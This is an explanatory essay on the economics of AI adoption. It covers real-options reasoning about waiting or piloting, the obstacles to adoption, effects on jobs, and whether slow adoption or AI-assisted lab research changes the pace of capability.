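A firm may delay installing AI because the technology is improving quickly, but waiting also gives up savings. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to install and saves $60,000 a year, and the firm is planning for two years. Installing it now gains $20,000. If the price and annual savings stay the same, installing it next year would lose $40,000 because only one year of savings would remain, so the firm should install it now.

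Suppose instead that next year's AI will save $180,000 a year. If the firm has built its system closely around today's model, it may capture only 20% of that improvement. Its saving in the second year would be

$60,000 + 0.2 × $120,000 = $84,000

Installing now would then gain $44,000 over the two years, but waiting a year would gain $80,000. Faster progress has made AI more valuable, but it has also made waiting the better choice. If the installed system could capture 80% of the improvement, installing now would gain $116,000 and again be the better choice.

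Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, develops this idea in a real-options model, which puts a value on being able to invest later. A firm can install AI fully, wait, or run a limited pilot from which its employees learn how to use AI well. Let m be the quality of today's best AI and M the uncertain quality of next year's. A system installed today will perform next year as if its quality were

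m + ρ(M - m)

where ρ is the share of the improvement it captures. A firm that has waited or run a pilot sees M before it decides, and can decide against installing if progress has been disappointing. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the value of waiting and of pilots, because the firm can profit from a good outcome and avoid a bad one. It does not change the expected value of installing now.

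A pilot is better than waiting only if what employees learn is worth more than the pilot costs. In one of Tewari's worked examples, with ρ at 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and installing now is worth -0.098. Raising ρ to 0.8 increases the value of installing now to 0.358 and does not change the other two values.

Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI companies, chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so they don't show how many firms should wait. The model also leaves out competitors, who could make waiting expensive. It is useful here mainly because it shows how adoption figures can be misread. A company with many pilots and few finished systems might be struggling to change, or it might be sensibly waiting for better technology. Waiting probably makes more sense for AI than it did for telephone switches or kiosks, because AI is improving faster. It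 makes little sense for a chatbot subscription, which the supplier upgrades and the customer can cancel.

### Which obstacles still apply?

The obstacles that slowed earlier machines do not all carry over to AI with the same force.

| Obstacle | For AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment at each site | Weaker | People can use AI on devices they already own |
| Unfamiliarity | Weaker | Users can type or speak in ordinary language |
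| Network effects | Mostly weaker | A chatbot is useful to its first user |
| Checking for errors | Persists | Somebody must find mistakes before they cause harm |
| Law and liability | Persists | A person or company remains responsible for the result |
| Customers' trust | Persists in some services | Some customers want a person |
| Reorganising work | Unknown | AI may do part of the work, but firms must still agree to change |
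| Labour opposition | Unknown | AI affects professions with more influence over their own rules |

Many of the earlier machines spread slowly because they saved little money, but price seems to matter less for AI so far. Appel and colleagues found that businesses used Claude most for tasks that cost relatively more to run, which suggests they cared more about what the model could do than about its price. But those businesses were early adopters, and the price of the model doesn't include what they spent connecting it to their own systems.

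Checking can use up much of the saving. Esposito and Zhang include it in a formula for the labour that remains after automation:

l = 1 - (1 - v)a

Here *a* is the share of tasks that AI does, and *v* is the time a person spends reviewing and correcting its work, as a fraction of the time the task used to take. If AI does 80% of the tasks and checking takes a quarter of the original time, the firm still needs 40% of the labour. If checking takes three-quarters of the time, it needs 80%. A more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to correct, but the reviewer may still have to read everything to find them. Firms make large savings when they feel able to check only a sample of the work, or none of it.

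The law can slow or speed the adoption of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors who use AI remain subject to malpractice claims, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. A doctor may keep checking a system that is more accurate than most doctors, because a mistake could still lead to a lawsuit. Laws can also remove obstacles in advance, as American legislation on electronic signatures and digital images of cheques did for mobile banking.

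Customers' trust will probably matter more in some services than others. Few people care who updates a spreadsheet, but many may want a person to tell them about a serious illness. The history of self-checkout suggests that customers who reject a poor machine may accept a better one, so today's reluctance could shrink as AI improves.

Inside firms, the evidence on reorganisation is discouraging but hard to interpret. Costa cites research by MIT's Project NANDA which found that about 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, blames obstacles around the model, such as scattered data, access permissions and unclear responsibility. He describes six stages that a project must pass, from choosing a model to earning a profit. If 60% of projects passed each stage, the share that passed all six would be

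0.6^6 = 0.047

or about 5%, which matches the reported result. But the 60% is invented, and a low success rate at one stage would give the same total. The figure of 95% also includes projects whose benefits were real but too small or too recent to show up in the accounts.

Some of the preparation that firms still lack is expensive. Appel and colleagues found that AI often needs detailed information about a firm before it can do complex work there, and suggest that some firms will have to modernise their data first. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. These customers would need the engineers less if AI could already do all the reorganising.

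Unions seldom delayed the earlier machines except by persuading governments to pass laws. Doctors and lawyers may be better placed to do that than telephone operators or cashiers were, because their professional bodies already help set the rules for their work. But the developers in METR's study show that skilled workers sometimes welcome AI, at least while it makes their work easier and does not threaten their jobs.

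### How the speed of adoption affects jobs

Jobs may change later than adoption does, and a slow spread can make the losses smaller as well as later. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI reduces the hours firms pay for by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. The slower spread gives existing firms time to expand and new firms time to start hiring while the old tasks disappear. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but two forecasters could agree about what AI will be able to do and disagree about unemployment because they expect it to spread at different speeds.

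Up to early 2026, the two economists found no sign that hiring or job losses differed between workplaces in industries more and less exposed to AI. Their model predicts this if AI spreads gradually, but they acknowledge that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Schickling describes AI as still in its "ATM phase", but the number of tellers stayed steady for decades and then fell by about 40%, which is a reason for caution.

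### When slow adoption would delay capability

A ten-year lag in AI's economic effects would not change when AI becomes capable of a task unless slow adoption also slowed development. It could do so by leaving developers with less money or feedback.

AI companies fund research and computing power from revenue and investment. If customers adopted AI too slowly, revenue would fall short of expectations, investors would put in less, and development would slow. The growth in businesses' spending on generative AI suggests this had not happened by 2025. It could still happen, because AI companies commit money years ahead on the assumption that revenue will keep growing quickly.

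*Lab vs. Life* finds that people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress disagree centrally about whether developers need feedback from real use to improve AI. Those who expect fast progress tend to assume that a laboratory can develop very advanced AI largely by itself. Narayanan argues that adoption limits innovation, because developers learn from what happens when people use their products.

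Slow adoption may delay AI progress on some tasks but not others. A computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof within seconds, so a laboratory can give a model extensive practice at both without any customers. A medical treatment or business strategy may take years to show results, and the developer may never see them. Slow adoption in hospitals could therefore delay progress in medical AI without affecting programming. Feedback on ordinary conversation is plentiful because hundreds of millions of people use AI systems every week.

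### AI inside the laboratories

Laboratories can also use AI to develop better AI, which does not require it to spread through the wider economy. A laboratory owns the model, employs expert users, and can change its own procedures without persuading outside customers, so most of the obstacles in the earlier cases are weak or missing. The closest of those cases is the McDonald's kiosks, where one company's decision covered thousands of restaurants.

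In programming, such companies can be far ahead of others. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 75% by spring 2026, with developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. A logistic curve through those points takes about three years to rise from 10% to 90%. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, tracks a range of companies, and its *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that AI wrote about 27% of the code their developers accepted into their products. Google and DX may count AI's contribution differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

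Research may speed up less than a high share of AI-written code suggests, because laboratories have bottlenecks of their own. If researchers spend half of a project writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, an AI that writes code instantly can at most double their pace. Further gains would require more computing power or better choices about which experiments to run. Even so, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described in September 2026 how it was using AI to speed up its own research, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was concerned enough about the acceleration to call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

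Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove the outside limits on building and deploying powerful systems. But while a shortage of computer chips would slow a laboratory's research directly, a hospital's reluctance to use AI would slow that research only through lost revenue or feedback. The history of cash machines and self-checkout is evidence about limits on deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.
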